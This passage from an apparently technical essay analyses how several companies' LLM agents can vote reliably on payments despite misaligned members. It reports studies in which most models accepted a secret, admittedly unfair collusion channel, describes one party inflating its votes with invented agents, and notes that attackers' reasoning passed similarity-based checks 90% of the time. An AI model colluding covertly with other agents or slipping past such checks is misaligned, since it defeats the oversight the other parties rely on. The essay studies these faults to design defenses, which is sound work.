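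A channel for votes also doesn't prevent private conversations. The calculations with f = 2 assume that D and E coordinate, so a secret line between them changes little, but a secret line to A could raise f to three. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret channel to one other player in a game and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but when they weren't told it was unfair, Claude accepted 100% of the time and Qwen 58%. These games had no real victims, and an alliance formed only if the chosen partner also agreed. Only 30% of GPT-4.1's attempts to share the channel succeeded, mainly because it often chose Claude.

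One party may also run several agents. Each can have its own key and chip and cast a single vote under number 7, so no rule against equivocation applies. If E's company adds two more agents under invented names, four of the seven agents are misaligned and can approve any payment without the others. Reid and colleagues list agent populations that replicate themselves among the risks of open environments. Five known companies can prevent such extra votes by fixing the list of voters beforehand, with one vote per company. On public infrastructure, somebody has to check who controls each key.

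Even honest agents can fail together if they are copies of one model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as crashes and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough. But a mistaken agent still votes, unlike a crashed one, so the majority will be wrong if too many agents make the same mistake. Suppose each of five agents approves 5% of bad payments. A majority will approve about 0.12% of bad payments if the agents' errors are independent, but 5% if all five always err together.

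Copies of the same model tend to behave alike. In the tests by Zeng and Rudzicz, Llama-3.1-8B accepted the secret channel in all 500 offers, so in a group of five copies, probably none would refuse. In the stag game, DeepSeek-V3 permanently stopped cooperating after a betrayal in all 19 of the main experiment's trials in which it was an honest player, while Qwen2.5-72B did so in only 2 of 15. The companies would therefore be better off using models from different developers.

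### Replaying the code around the model

The translation by Clement and colleagues lets a protocol designed for crashes tolerate Byzantine members by having recipients replay the sender's program on its signed inputs. A language model does not fit this scheme. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that two correct agents with the same inputs can produce different acceptable answers. If C reran E's model and got "reject" where E had sent "approve", C could not conclude that E had cheated. C would also need E's model and all of E's private inputs, and checking each step would take perhaps 15 seconds of model time.

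Accepting answers that are merely similar does not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues converted agents' written reasons into vectors and accepted those within 0.65 radians of a central vector. A tenth of the honest agents' reasons lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while the attackers' typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85. The most evasive attacks passed 90% of the time. When the researchers imposed a stricter output format, honest answers became about twenty times more alike and attacks stood out. The comparison may therefore work for short, structured answers, but it does not work for free text.

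*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to models because models are unpredictable. That conclusion seems too strong, since Bracha's echoes and the witnesses' cosignatures work regardless of how the sender arrived at its message. Only the replay needs a predictable program, and that program does not have to include the model.

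The companies can treat the model as an outside source of input and have ordinary code do everything else:

1. The model reads the case and returns one of two words, "approve" or "reject".
2. The code signs this word as vote number 7 and sends it through the channel.
3. It collects the other votes and checks their evidence.
4. It counts them and announces the result, together with the votes it used.
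5. Recipients run the same code on those votes and ignore the announcement if they get a different result.

This restores the translation for everything after step 1. E cannot invent a vote from B, miscount, or announce a release with only two approvals. To the others, E's code appears either correct or silent, so a suitable crash-tolerant protocol can work with 2f + 1 agents if the channel prevents equivocation and the messages are signed. All honest agents that reach a result then reach the same one.

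It does not restore any check on the model's judgement. E can approve a payment that the balance reports plainly rule out, and its operator can keep calling the model until it returns the desired word. The companies can limit this by moving factual checks into the code, which could, for example, reject any approval when the signed balance reports show too little money. *PCM* (2026) proposes something similar for messages between agents. A signer outside the sending agent's control attaches the log records behind each claim, with inclusion proofs, so that an agent asked to refund $120 can check the grounds for the request.

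It also seems better to handle faults in code than to warn the model about them. In the number game, mentioning possible Byzantine agents cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were present. El Mir and colleagues found a similar effect when they let each player see only its two neighbours' announcements. All four players cooperated in every round when the prompt did not mention this restriction, but in only 5% of rounds when it did. The prompts without the warning also left out the number of players, so the warning may not explain the whole difference.

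If the models can't tamper with the voting code, f is the number of dishonest companies rather than misaligned agents, as it is when the companies run the witnesses themselves. If at most one company cheats, Bracha's echoes are enough, because they require at least four programs and there are five. The agents would need no chips, logs or blockchain, and a vote would take about three message delays, which is well under a second on an ordinary internet connection.
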